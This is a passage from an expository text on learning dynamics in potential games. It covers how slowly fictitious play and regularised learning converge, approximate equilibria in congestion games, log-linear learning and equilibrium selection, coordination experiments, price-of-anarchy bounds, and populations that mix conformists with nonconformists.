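| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
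| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs from 1 to 7 form a spiral that starts at the bottom left. Agents who start there and best-respond one at a time reach 7, the only equilibrium, in six switches. Under fictitious play they follow the same spiral, but they first get a payoff of 2 in round 2, 3 in round 4, 4 in round 11, 5 in round 38, 6 in round 174 and 7 in round 990.

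The last wait shows why this takes so long. When the row agent moves to row 2 in round 174, column 2 has a total of 815 points from past play and column 3 has none. After that, column 3 would earn 7 points a round and column 2 earns 6, so column 3 takes 815 rounds to catch up. Each wait adds to the totals that the next choice has to catch up with. If we extend the spiral to six choices per agent, the same arithmetic puts the arrival at about round 4.6 million, compared with ten switches under best response.

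Panageas and colleagues proved that when each agent has *n* choices and the agents start at the beginning of the spiral, the number of rounds needed to converge grows at least in proportion to 4ⁿ((*n*/2 − 2)!)⁴, however the agents break ties. If the starting state is random, the lower bound on the expected number of rounds is smaller by a factor of *n*².

Agents change their choices more gradually under follow the regularised leader, but Anagnostides and colleagues proved that it can also be exponentially slow. They add a row and a column with large losses to a similar spiral, so that agents who begin by choosing uniformly at random soon reach its start. With *m* choices per agent, reaching an ε-equilibrium can take 2^(Ω(*m* log *m*)) rounds, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to *m* log *m*. The slowness does not come from demanding extreme precision, because ε shrinks only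 polynomially as *m* grows.

The result holds for any penalty that treats all choices alike, and for learning rates that fall like 1/*t*^α with 0 ≤ α < 1. After *t* rounds, one agent takes about *t*^α rounds to shift from one choice to the next, while the other needs a number proportional to *t* to react. The first agent therefore finishes shifting before the other responds, and the pair cannot cut across the spiral.

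Mirror descent, a related family of rules, adjusts an agent's current probabilities using only the latest payoffs. With a smooth penalty, a small adjustment means that the agent has little to gain by changing its strategy, and the agents come within a margin of order ε of an equilibrium after about 1/ε² rounds. Under follow the regularised leader, the adjustments become small just as soon, but an agent that could still gain by switching actions may barely adjust because its current action built up a lead in total payoff in earlier rounds.

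In the earlier example, the driver's totals favour one road by 1,000 points when the other becomes better by 1 point a day. Gradient ascent, a form of mirror descent, starts moving the driver to the better road at once, because the old lead affects its updates only through the current probabilities. Exponential weights belongs to both families and can still be slow. With a learning rate of 1, the old lead leaves the better road with a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which takes about 1,000 days to recover.

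Anagnostides and colleagues also found an upper limit on convergence time for all no-regret rules. If agents take turns and update only when they gain at least ε, they reach a 2ε-equilibrium within exp(O(1/ε²)) rounds. The potential limits the number of such updates, and the wait before each one is at most a fixed multiple of the time already elapsed.

Fictitious play can be even slower with many agents. In a snake game where each state's payoff is its position on the path, the agents spend at least (*k* − 1)! rounds at the *k*th state. With *n* agents, the path can contain a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ states, so the total time can be doubly exponential in *n*.

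Continuous best-response dynamics can converge exponentially fast in some potential games, which may seem to contradict these bounds. In this process, the state *x* moves directly towards the current best response *b*, so that d*x*/d*t* = *b* − *x*. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (Swenson, Murray and Kar, 2017) shows that in regular potential games, whose equilibria survive small changes in payoffs, the distance to equilibrium from almost every starting point is at most *c*e⁻ᵗ for some constant *c*. Once the best response stops changing, the remaining distance shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time.

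The results are compatible because *c* depends on the game and the starting point, and can be very large. The two processes also have different time scales. Round *t* of fictitious play moves the agents' past shares about 1/*t* of the way to the best response, so *t* rounds correspond to about ln *t* units of continuous time. The 990 rounds in the small spiral equal about 6.9 units, and the 4.6 million rounds in the larger one equal about 15.3.

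### Ignoring small gains

Agents who ignore small gains make fewer switches before they stop, as in games with infinitely many choices. In a congestion game with non-negative costs that never fall as use increases, *n* agents make at most 100*n* switches in total if each switches only to save at least 1 per cent of *C*, the highest cost any of them can face. But an agent whose own cost is far below *C* may then ignore a saving that is large relative to that cost.

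Chien and Sinclair (2011), in *Convergence to approximate Nash equilibria in congestion games*, define an ε-equilibrium as a state in which no agent can cut its own cost by more than a fraction ε. They assume that all agents have the same options and that one more user multiplies a resource's cost by at most α. At each step, the agent with the largest percentage saving moves, provided the saving exceeds ε. If costs are positive whole numbers, the agents stop after at most about (*n*α/ε) ln(*nC*) switches.

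1. Suppose Ann moves. Bob could have adopted her new choice at no more than α times her new cost, but his percentage saving would have been no larger than hers. His current cost is therefore at most α times Ann's old cost.
2. This holds for everyone, so the costs of all *n* agents add up to at most *n*α times Ann's old cost. Rosenthal's sum is no larger than that total.
3. Ann saves more than a share ε of her old cost, so the sum falls by more than a share ε/(*n*α).
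4. The sum starts at *nC* or less and shrinks by at least this proportion at every switch, which gives the limit.

With 100 agents, α = 2, ε = 0.1 and *C* = 1,000, the upper bound is about 23,000 switches. Chien and Sinclair prove a similar bound for any order of turns that gives every agent a chance to move within each period of fixed length.

Agents can also have different tolerances. The number of times a tolerant agent is dissatisfied has a polynomial upper bound that does not depend on the other agents' tolerances, but the last of these times can come exponentially late. In one example, a tolerant agent has no worthwhile move until the others have solved a PLS-complete problem.

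The exact problem remains PLS-complete under the same conditions, even with α = 2, so the gain in speed comes from accepting an approximation. The size of the savings that the approximation ignores depends on the costs. At ε = 0.1, a commuter who can cut a 40-minute trip to 25 would switch, because the saving is 37.5 per cent. If everyone's trip also included an unavoidable 160 minutes, the exact equilibria would be the same, but the saving would be only 7.5 per cent and the commuter would not switch.

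*The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (2011) proved that finding an ε-equilibrium is PLS-complete in symmetric games with bounded jumps if costs can be both positive and negative. Positive and negative costs can cancel, so an agent's total cost may be tiny even when the resources it uses have large effects on the potential.

### Typical games and hard ones

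Games that take exponentially long may be rare. In *Complexity and Optimality of the Best Response Algorithm in Random Potential Games*, Durand and Gaujal (2016) drew the potential of every state independently at random and let agents best-respond in a fixed rotation. For *N* agents with *A* choices each, the worst case is *NA*^(*N*−1) turns, but the average is about 1.78*N* for large *N*. With ten agents and three choices each, the worst case is 196,830 turns, while the formula for the average gives about 18.

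The agents visit about ln *N* states on average, plus a constant of at most about 1.78. Let *q* be the probability that the next agent can improve. An agent that switches picks its best available choice, which raises the potential and makes further improvement less likely. On average, each switch lowers ln *q* by about 1. The population is likely to be at rest once *q* is around 1/*N*, which takes about ln *N* switches. On the other turns, the agent finds no better choice and stays put.

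These averages do not carry over to games with more structure. For 300 agents, the formula gives an average of fewer than eight states, but the 300 ice-cream sellers needed 50 switches to settle from a 100–200 split. In the beach game, states one switch apart have similar potentials, whereas a random potential can jump close to its maximum in a few switches. Durand and Gaujal acknowledge that good average performance may not extend to real-world games.

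Newer simulations by Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest that even simultaneous best response usually reaches a pure equilibrium in random potential games with three or more agents, with a probability that approached 1 as the number of choices grew. With two agents, the process usually ends in a cycle. Simultaneous best response was also substantially faster than a gradient-based learning rule, but the gradient-based rule tended to reach equilibria with moderately higher payoffs.

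Smoothed analysis lies between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary designs the game, and random noise then slightly changes its numbers. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) argues that hard congestion games are "fragile" under such changes. If the potential has a modest range, an exponentially long path needs many extremely small gains, and noise tends to remove them.

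Noise is less likely to help the agents on the spiral, where successive payoffs differ by a full point and the delay comes from accumulated totals. They need a shorter memory, since agents who respond only to the current state finish in six switches.

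## Which settled state is reached, and how good it is

A population that settles quickly may still settle in a poor state. In a finite game with an exact potential, a state with the highest potential is always satisfactory, but not necessarily the best for the population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the potential is highest when both suspects confess, which is also when their combined payoff is lowest. In the large-population example with two roads, drivers settle into an average trip of 23⅓ minutes, although an even split would average 22.5.

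Hoefer and Suri (2011), in *Dynamics in Network Interaction Games*, note that the total payoff can be arbitrarily bad in a state that maximizes the potential. The field's terminology can obscure this. For example, *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) calls a state that maximizes the potential an "efficient" equilibrium, regardless of the agents' payoffs.

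Many games have several satisfactory states, and the one that agents reach can depend on where they start and who moves first. If agents occasionally make mistakes, this dependence fades over time, and the potential determines which states they spend most of their time in.

### Log-linear learning

In log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993, one randomly drawn agent gets a turn at each step and uses the logit rule. Agent *i* picks choice *a* with probability

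e^(*u*ᵢ(*a*, *x*₋ᵢ)/η) / Σ_b e^(*u*ᵢ(*b*, *x*₋ᵢ)/η),

where the sum runs over all its choices *b* and η is again the noise level. The name comes from the fact that the logarithm of the odds between two choices is proportional to their payoff difference.

Every choice always has some probability, so the agents never stop for good. But the share of time they spend in each state does settle. If the game has an exact potential *P*, the long-run share for state *x* is

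π(*x*) = e^(*P*(*x*)/η) / Σ_y e^(*P*(*y*)/η).

The proof compares the traffic between neighbouring states.

1. Suppose *x* and *y* differ only in agent *i*'s choice. Agent *i* is equally likely to get the turn in either state, and the denominator of the logit formula is the same in both, because it depends only on the others' choices. The probability of moving from *x* to *y*, divided by the probability of moving back, is therefore e^((*u*ᵢ(*y*) − *u*ᵢ(*x*))/η).
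2. Since the potential is exact, this equals e^((*P*(*y*) − *P*(*x*))/η), which is π(*y*)/π(*x*).
3. So if the agents spend a share π of their time in each state, they move from *x* to *y* exactly as often as from *y* to *x*.
4. This holds for every pair of neighbouring states, so the shares stay constant. The agents can get from any state to any other, which means that no other shares stay constant, and the process approaches these from every starting state.

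Physicists use the same formula for particles that interact at a given temperature. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) notes that log-linear learning in a potential game is the same random process as Glauber dynamics in physics.

If the potential of *x* is higher than that of *y* by *d*, the agents spend e^(*d*/η) times as long in *x* as in *y*. This ratio grows without limit as the noise η goes to zero, so with little noise the agents spend almost all their time where the potential is highest. A state is called stochastically stable if the share of time spent in it does not go to zero as η goes to zero.

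### Two people and a joint project

Suppose two people play the joint-project game with the same payoffs as before. Hoefer and Suri give a simple potential for any symmetric two-by-two game. It is zero when the players' choices differ and equals what either player would lose by switching when they match.

| State | Payoffs | Potential | Time at η = 1 | Time at η = ½ | Time at η = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
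| Both join | 4, 4 | 1 | 22% | 12% | 1.8% |
| Only one joins (two states) | 0 for the one who joins, 3 for the other | 0 | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Both work alone | 2, 2 | 2 | 61% | 85% | 98.1% |

Both equilibria are stable against a single small mistake, but mistakenly working alone loses less than mistakenly joining, so it happens more often. At η = ¼, a person whose partner has joined loses 1 by working alone, and does so on 1.8 per cent of turns. A person whose partner works alone loses 2 by joining, and does so on only 0.03 per cent of turns. After either mistake, the next turn is about equally likely to correct it or to make the other person switch too. On average, the pair therefore takes about 110 turns to go from joining to working alone, and about 6,000 to go back.

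These people are worse off when they make fewer mistakes. Their average payoff drops from 2.37 each at η = 1 to 2.04 at η = ¼, because they spend less time on the joint project as the noise falls.

### How much the selection result depends on its premises

The derivation requires an exact potential, agents that take turns one at a time, and logit errors. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, showed that the potential's maximum may not be selected in games without an exact potential. Their method adds up "waste", the payoff an agent gives up by not choosing a best response. A state is stochastically stable if the agents can reach it from all other states with the least total waste.

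An example shows why a weighted potential is not enough. Ann and Bob choose between two cafés, with this potential:

| | Bob at A | Bob at B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann at A | 6 | 2 |
| Ann at B | 0 | 5 |

If each person's payoff equals the potential, Ann and Bob spend nearly all their time together at A when the noise is small. When they are together at A, the least harmful mistake that separates them is Bob's move to B, which lowers his payoff by 4. When they are together at B, it is Ann's move to A, which lowers her payoff by only 3.

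If we double all of Ann's payoffs, the same function is a weighted potential, and it is still highest when both are at A. But when both are at B, Ann now loses 6 if she moves by mistake, while Bob loses 5 if he does. The smallest loss that separates them is therefore 5 at B and only 4 at A, so they now spend nearly all their time at B, although both prefer to meet at A.

The result can fail when agents revise simultaneously, even with an exact potential. *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2016) discusses a game in which two agents each choose *a* or *b*, and both get 1 unless both choose *b*, when they get 0. If both are playing *a*, neither loses by switching alone, so each is as likely to pick *b* as *a*, and they may both pick *b* when they revise together. If one turn in three goes to the first agent, one to the second and one to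 both, they spend about 3 per cent of their time at (*b*, *b*), which is not an equilibrium, however small the noise.

This example also exposed an error in the 2010 paper, in which Alós-Ferrer and Netzer claimed that agents who sometimes revise together still converge to equilibria in a broad class of games. The proof needed an extra condition, such as unique best responses. Their later theorem covers games in which, from every state, some sequence of best responses leads to a strict equilibrium. In such games, only strict equilibria are stochastically stable, provided each agent sometimes revises alone. The theorem does not determine which strict equilibrium the agents favour.

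In some games, the order of turns doesn't affect which state is selected. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2012) proved in *Robust stochastic stability* that, however turns are specified, logit errors select the potential's maximum in symmetric two-action games where an agent gains more from the higher action when others take it too. The joint project is one of these games. A related generalisation in *Log-linear dynamics and local potential* also relies on this reinforcement, and an example in that paper shows that the result can fail without it.

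Two other changes are less damaging. In the first, an agent compares its current choice with just one randomly drawn alternative instead of all of them. The balance between neighbouring states still holds, and *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites Marden and Shamma's theorem that this binary version selects the potential's maximum. The second is a small change to the payoffs. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) considers games whose payoff differences are close to those of an exact potential game. In these games, the stochastically stable states approximately maximise the nearby game's potential. This result doesn't help much when Ann's payoffs are doubled, because that change is too large.

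The form of the noise also matters. Suppose the two people in the joint-project game make a mistake on 1 per cent of their turns, regardless of how much payoff they lose by it. A mistake is then equally likely in either equilibrium, so the pair spends as much time on the joint project as working alone. This remains true however rare the mistakes become.

### When people differ

A strict convention, in which everybody does the same thing, is unrealistic when people have different preferences. Neary and Newton (2017), in *Heterogeneity in preferences and behavior in threshold models*, studied log-linear learning on networks of such people. They identified a class of networks in which people who prefer different actions nearly always end up behaving differently, however weak their preferences, provided the network is large enough.

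*Random utility coordination games on networks* (Pęski, 2025) shows that the potential's maximum can usefully predict where a population settles even when there is no noise in the agents' choices. The agents are conformists with randomly drawn thresholds, and each has many neighbours who individually have little influence. In one simulation of about 60,000 agents, 30 per cent always take an action, 30 per cent never do, and the other 40 per cent take it if at least 55 per cent of their neighbours do. If everyone observed the whole population, it could settle with either 30 or 70 per cent taking the action.

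The potential of the population game determines which of these states Pęski's theory favours. As the share taking the action grows from 30 to 70 per cent, the potential changes by the integral of (share − threshold). The average share over this range is 50 per cent, which is below the threshold of 55 per cent, so the potential is higher at 30 per cent. With a threshold of 40 per cent, it is higher at 70 per cent.

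On a network with random links, the simulated agents could still settle near either level. On a city-like grid, where each agent had about 120 neighbours in the surrounding square, most equilibria were near the favoured level. Small areas of the grid that happen to contain many willing people can start a wave that spreads from neighbourhood to neighbourhood. Pęski proved that all sufficiently large networks of this kind almost always have an equilibrium near the favoured level, and that some have no equilibria elsewhere. An analyst who doesn't know the network therefore has a reason to predict that level, although a particular population may settle elsewhere.

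### Minimum effort in the laboratory

In an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, seven groups of 14 to 16 people played a game for ten rounds. Everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Someone who works harder than the rest pays for the extra effort and gains nothing, and someone who works less lowers the minimum and loses more than they save. Everyone earns $1.30 a round if all choose 7, but only $0.70 if all choose 1.

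In the first round, 33 of the 107 participants chose an effort of 7 and only two chose 1. By the tenth round, 77 chose 1, and the lowest effort was 1 in every group.

Monderer and Shapley noticed that the potential fits this outcome. The game has the exact potential

*P* = 0.20 × (lowest effort) − 0.10 × (sum of all efforts).

If all *n* people choose effort *e*, the potential is *P* = (0.20 − 0.10*n*)*e*. With more than two people, *P* is highest at *e* = 1, although total payoffs are highest at *e* = 7. When effort costs nothing, *P* is highest at 7, and most people chose 7 when van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost. That result is weaker evidence, because nobody can lose by choosing 7 when effort is free.

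Monderer and Shapley cautioned that the fit might be a coincidence, since they had no explanation of why people would maximise a potential. Potential maximisation also doesn't explain why 12 of 14 fixed pairs settled on 7, because with *n* = 2 the potential is equal at all seven equilibria.

Log-linear learning offers an explanation, but it describes play over a very long time in which one person revises at a time, whereas these groups chose simultaneously for ten rounds. In *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, Crawford (1997) stresses that the first few rounds can lock a group into an equilibrium. In another experiment by van Huyck and colleagues, payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum, and groups stayed at whatever median they started with.

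A better test changes the potential without changing the equilibria. In experiments by Goeree and Holt, people in randomly matched pairs chose efforts between 110 and 170. Each received the lower of the two efforts minus *c* times their own. Any common effort is an equilibrium whether *c* is ¼ or ¾. The potential at a common effort *e* is (1 − 2*c*)*e*, so it is highest at 170 when *c* is ¼ and at 110 when *c* is ¾. By the last rounds, average effort was about 159 when *c* was ¼ and 126 when it was ¾. Goeree and Holt compared the data with a "stochastic potential", which includes noise and so predicts averages inside the range rather than at its ends.

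People respond to the cost of effort even without a chance to learn. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt had people play a similar game only once, and they mostly chose high efforts when effort cost little and low efforts when it cost a lot. Goeree and Holt attribute such patterns to "noisy introspection" about what others will do. The potential can therefore predict behaviour well even when log-linear learning does not cause it.

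Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax (2016) analysed mistakes in a laboratory coordination game on networks. They found that 96 per cent of decisions were best responses to the current state, and that deviations were less common when they reduced the player's payoff more. This favours logit errors over errors with a fixed probability. However, some people deviated more than others and past payoffs affected deviations, and the exact formula does not allow for either effect.

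### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Two ratios measure how much a population loses by settling on its own. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. The two roads have only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 23⅓/22.5, or about 1.04.

The ratios can differ when there are several equilibria. Suppose ten people can travel on a coach that costs £10 to hire or one that costs £5, and the passengers on each coach split its cost equally. If everyone takes the expensive coach, each pays £1, and anyone who switched alone would pay £5. If everyone takes the cheap coach, each pays 50p. Both are equilibria, so the price of anarchy is 2 and the price of stability is 1.

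A potential that stays close to the total cost gives an upper bound on the price of stability. One example is a congestion game in which each resource costs *ak* + *b* per user when *k* agents use it, where *a* and *b* are nonnegative. Here *C* is the total cost and *T* is Rosenthal's sum.

1. A resource with *k* users adds *ak*² + *bk* to *C* and *ak*(*k* + 1)/2 + *bk* to *T*. The second amount is at least half the first and never exceeds it, so *C*/2 ≤ *T* ≤ *C* in every state.
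2. Let *x* be a state with the lowest *T*. It has the highest potential, so it is an equilibrium.
3. Let *z* be a state with the lowest total cost. Then *C*(*x*) ≤ 2*T*(*x*) ≤ 2*T*(*z*) ≤ 2*C*(*z*).

The price of stability is therefore at most 2. When passengers split a fixed cost, *T* lies between *C* and (1 + ½ + … + 1/*n*)*C*, so the bound for ten passengers is about 2.93.

The proof bounds the cost of every state with the highest potential. Agents who use log-linear learning with little noise spend most of their time in these states in the long run, so the bound applies to them too. It doesn't apply to agents who stop at the first equilibrium they reach. Hoefer and Suri point out that even computing a potential maximiser can be NP-complete, so there may be no quick way to reach one.

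Bounding the price of anarchy requires an argument that covers every equilibrium. For the same congestion games, Roughgarden's smoothness method compares an equilibrium *x* with the best state *z*. No agent can lower its cost by switching alone from its choice in *x* to its choice in *z*, so *C*(*x*) is at most the sum of the costs the agents would face if each made that switch alone. That sum is at most (5/3)*C*(*z*) + (1/3)*C*(*x*). Rearranging gives *C*(*x*) ≤ (5/2)*C*(*z*), so the price of anarchy is at most 2.5.

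### Worst cases that learners leave

The bound of 2.5 is tight, meaning some game reaches it. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, argue that learning agents move away from the equilibria in the standard examples.

One of these examples has three drivers and six roads, and each road takes as many minutes as there are cars on it. Each driver has a street and a lane, which together form their short route. Their long route uses the other two drivers' streets and the next driver's lane. If all three take their long routes, each street has two cars and each lane has one, so every trip takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. A driver who switched to their short route would share the street with two other cars and the lane with one, so the trip would still take 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, with a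 total travel time of 15 minutes. If all three take their short routes, the total is 6 minutes.

The bad equilibrium depends on exact indifference. A driver saves 2 minutes by taking the short route for each of the others who takes theirs. The short route is thus never slower, and it is strictly quicker if either of the others has any chance of taking theirs. Rosenthal's sum is 12 when two or three drivers take long routes, 10 when one does and 6 when none do. The bad equilibrium therefore has the lowest potential in the game. (Piliouras and colleagues call it the maximum, because they use a potential that agents try to reduce.)

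The worst equilibria in the standard examples are provably unstable whenever learning improves the potential everywhere outside equilibrium. For a broad class of smooth learning rules, a randomly chosen starting point has zero probability of leading to one of them. In a four-driver example, the bad equilibrium is a saddle point, and play can linger near it for a long time before moving on to the best state.

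Piliouras and colleagues add that these equilibria remain poor predictions even if small changes to the payoffs make them strict, because few starting points lead to them. How few depends on the learning rule. Suppose an extra 0.1 minutes on each short route makes the bad equilibrium strict, with a ratio of 15/6.3, or about 2.4. If the drivers gradually adjust their probabilities in proportion to the time saved, they reach it only when their three initial probabilities of taking the short route add up to less than 0.075, which is true of about 7 in 100,000 starting points. But if they start with randomly chosen routes and best-respond one at a time in random order, they reach it a quarter of the time. One of the eight starting states is the bad equilibrium itself. In three others, only one driver is on a short route, and that driver has a one-in-three chance of moving first and joining the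 others on the long routes.

Other inefficient equilibria attract learners strongly. Log-linear learning leads both people to work alone instead of on the joint project, which gives them half of what they could get. So the instability of the standard examples does not show that learning generally avoids bad outcomes. It is a reason not to treat the 2.5 bound as a forecast for congestion games, though the bound remains correct.

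A second objection is that the ratio can change even when incentives do not. If all three drivers' trips were 1.9 minutes shorter whichever route they took, their incentives would be the same, but the ratio of the bad equilibrium to the best state would rise from 5/2 to 3.1/0.1, or 31. The usual assumption that *b* is not negative limits such changes. Piliouras and colleagues argue that it also excludes realistic costs, such as those of a machine that takes 1 second for the first job and 2 more for each further job, or 2*k* − 1 seconds for *k* jobs. They proved that if *b* can be negative, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even when all actual costs are positive and there are only two agents with two choices each.

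Learning can also produce worse outcomes than any equilibrium. Suppose a large population chooses between two identical roads, and the travel time on each road is the share of drivers using it raised to the power *p*. At the only equilibrium, half the drivers take each road and the average time is (½)^*p*, the lowest possible. If the drivers respond so strongly that they all switch roads together every day, each trip takes 1, which is 2^*p* times as long, or 16 times as long when *p* = 4, although the price of anarchy is 1. Piliouras and colleagues proved that common learning rules with large enough steps can produce losses of this size.

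## Mixing conformists, nonconformists and imitators

When agents switch one at a time, conformists always raise the threshold potential and nonconformists always lower it. In a network with both, the potential can rise and fall indefinitely, so it no longer guarantees that switching stops. Such mixtures are common. Ramazi and Roohi (2022), in *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators*, give the example of technology firms, some of which start making a product once enough others do, while others leave a market when rivals enter.

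### One link is enough to lose the exact potential

Suppose Ann, a conformist, and Bob, a nonconformist, are neighbours. When Bob moves from 0 to 1, Ann's gain from playing 1 changes by her *s*, which is positive. When Ann makes the same move, Bob's gain from playing 1 changes by his *s*, which is negative. An exact potential requires these changes to be equal. A weighted potential requires them to be equal after dividing each by that agent's weight, so Ann and Bob would need weights of opposite sign. Weights must be positive, so the game has neither kind of potential.

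Adding neighbours doesn't stop Ann and Bob from switching, because the neighbours can all keep their current choices. Vanelli and colleagues' result for populations in which everyone observes everyone else therefore extends to any network with a link between the two types.

If Ann and Bob respond only to each other, they are playing matching pennies and never settle. But a mixed population without an exact potential can still settle. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) discusses a triangle of two conformists and one nonconformist. Each conformist wants to match the majority of its two neighbours, and the nonconformist wants to differ from it. Suppose all three keep their current choice when their neighbours are split.

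If the conformists disagree, one of them also disagrees with the nonconformist. That conformist differs from both its neighbours, so it switches. The nonconformist now matches both conformists, so it switches too, and then everyone is satisfied. No improvement path in the triangle has more than two switches. The game therefore has a generalised ordinal potential, although it has no exact or weighted one.

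### A test for equilibria

Vanelli and colleagues found a condition that determines whether a mixed population has a pure equilibrium when everyone observes everyone else. The condition can be checked separately for each possible number *m* of agents playing 1. An agent who plays 1 sees *m* − 1 others doing so, while an agent who plays 0 sees *m*. As before, a conformist plays 1 if at least *k* others do, and a nonconformist plays 1 if fewer than *k* others do, where the whole number *k* can differ between agents.

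- A conformist is satisfied with 1 if *k* is below *m*, and with 0 if *k* is above *m*. If *k* equals *m*, it is satisfied with neither, because it sees too few others when it plays 1 and enough when it plays 0.
- A nonconformist is satisfied with 1 if *k* is above *m*, and with 0 if *k* is below *m*. If *k* equals *m*, it is satisfied with either.

An equilibrium with *m* agents playing 1 exists if and only if no conformist has the threshold *m* and the choices that satisfy the agents can add up to exactly *m* agents playing 1. For *n* agents, this means checking *n* + 1 values of *m* rather than 2ⁿ states.

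For example, two conformists and two nonconformists are deciding whether to go to a party. Both nonconformists have a threshold of 2. The table compares two possible pairs of conformists.

| Number at the party (*m*) | How many would go if both conformists have threshold 2 | How many would go if the conformists have thresholds 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | one conformist cannot be satisfied |
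| 2 | neither conformist can be satisfied | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 2 | one conformist cannot be satisfied |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |

If both conformists have a threshold of 2, no row gives an equilibrium, so the friends never settle. If their thresholds are 1 and 3, there is an equilibrium with two people at the party: the conformist with threshold 1 and either nonconformist.

The group of friends that has an equilibrium still has no potential function of any kind. Starting from an empty party, the two nonconformists can arrive, followed by the conformist with threshold 1 and then the one with threshold 3. The nonconformists now find the party too crowded and leave one at a time. The conformist with threshold 3 leaves next, and the last conformist goes home because nobody else is there. All eight switches are better replies, and they can repeat forever. But from each of the 16 states, some sequence of better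 replies leads to an equilibrium, so if the friends take turns at random, they will almost surely reach one.

A finite mixed population may have no equilibrium, but this problem can disappear when the population is infinitely large. Let *H*(*z*) be the share of people who want to play 1 when a share *z* is playing 1. If thresholds are spread continuously within each type, *H* is continuous and stays between 0 and 1, so *H*(*z*) = *z* for some *z*. Vanelli and colleagues use this argument to show that such a population always has an equilibrium. In a finite population, the number of people playing 1 changes in whole steps, so their share may skip the value where *H*(*z*) = *z*.

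### Conformists with enough conformist neighbours

In a general network, the agents' positions matter as well as their thresholds. Arditti and colleagues call a group of conformists *r*-cohesive if each member has at least a share *r* of its links within the group. Suppose every agent's threshold is a share *r* of its neighbours, and the set of all conformists is *r*-cohesive. If all the conformists play 1, each is satisfied whatever the nonconformists do. With the conformists' actions fixed, the game among the nonconformists has a potential, so it has an equilibrium, which is also an equilibrium of the whole network. The same argument gives an equilibrium with all conformists playing 0 if each has at least a share 1 − *r* of its links with other conformists.

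Cohesion is sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium to exist. In one example with five conformists and one nonconformist, Arditti and colleagues remove a link, which leaves one conformist with too few conformist neighbours for cohesion. The network still has an equilibrium, but no longer has one after they remove another link.

A population may also fail to reach an equilibrium that exists. In a network like another of their examples, the members of two groups of four close friends each follow the majority of their neighbours. Ivy, also a conformist, has one friend in each group and a third friend, Jack, who knows only Ivy and always wants to differ from her. If the groups make opposite choices, each group's members keep their choice because most of their neighbours share it. Ivy's friends in the two groups disagree, so she follows Jack, who then switches to differ from her, and the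 two never stop switching. If both groups made the same choice, Ivy would follow them and everyone would settle.

Arditti and colleagues exclude such splits with a condition called indecomposability. It requires that, however the conformists are divided into a nonempty group playing 1 and a nonempty group playing 0, at least one of them wants to switch, even if all its nonconformist neighbours play its current action. In a network that is both cohesive and indecomposable, some sequence of best responses leads from every state to an equilibrium where the conformists agree. If agents take turns at random, the population therefore almost surely reaches an equilibrium.

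### Forty-two agents who need not settle

Ramazi and Roohi give an example in which random turns do not help. Each of the 42 agents sees how many others play A. The agents follow the same rules as the friends above, except that a nonconformist also plays A when the number of others doing so equals its threshold. The last column describes what happens once the population enters a particular set of states.

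| Kind of agent | Threshold | Number of agents | Behaviour within the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonconformist | 18 | 4 | always play A |
| Nonconformist | 9 | 3 | keep switching |
| Nonconformist | 8 | 1 | keeps switching |
| Nonconformist | 7 | 3 | keep switching |
| Conformist | 5 | 3 | always play A |
| Conformist | 10 | 2 | keep switching |
| Conformist | 14 | 10 | always play B |
| Conformist | 19 | 1 | always plays B |
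| Conformist | 25 | 15 | always play B |

Within this set, the number of A-players stays between 7 and 12. That is too few for the conformists with thresholds of 14 or more to play A, but enough for the three with a threshold of 5 to keep playing it. The nonconformists with a threshold of 18 also keep playing A, because the number never reaches their threshold. The other nine agents keep switching.

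A typical cycle starts with nine A-players. A nonconformist with threshold 9 joins them, making ten, and this attracts a conformist with threshold 10. There are now 11 A-players, so a nonconformist with threshold 9 sees ten others and leaves. The conformist then sees only nine others and leaves too.

We can check that these nine agents cannot settle. Seven agents always play A. Let *a* be the number of switching nonconformists who also play A.

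- If both switching conformists play A, each needs to see ten others, so *a* must be at least 2. But then at least 11 agents play A, and every switching nonconformist among them wants to leave.
- If only one of the conformists plays A, it needs *a* to be at least 3. The other sees one more A-player and stays out only if *a* is at most 1.
- If neither plays A, *a* must be at most 2. At least one of the three nonconformists with threshold 9 is then playing B, sees at most nine A-players, and wants to join.

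No order of turns can take the population out of this set, so randomizing the agents' turns only changes the population's path within it. Random turns can, however, break the cycles caused by simultaneous revision.

The same 42 agents have another set of states with 18 to 20 A-players, in which the conformist with threshold 19 and a nonconformist with threshold 18 take turns joining and leaving the A-players. The population also has an equilibrium, in which all 31 conformists play A and all 11 nonconformists play B. The long-run outcome depends on the starting state and sometimes on the order of turns. Ramazi and Roohi describe a class of such sets, in which some agents always play A, some always play B, and the others may keep switching. Their example shows that a population can fluctuate indefinitely even without mistakes, changing payoffs or an uneven network.

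### Copying the highest earner

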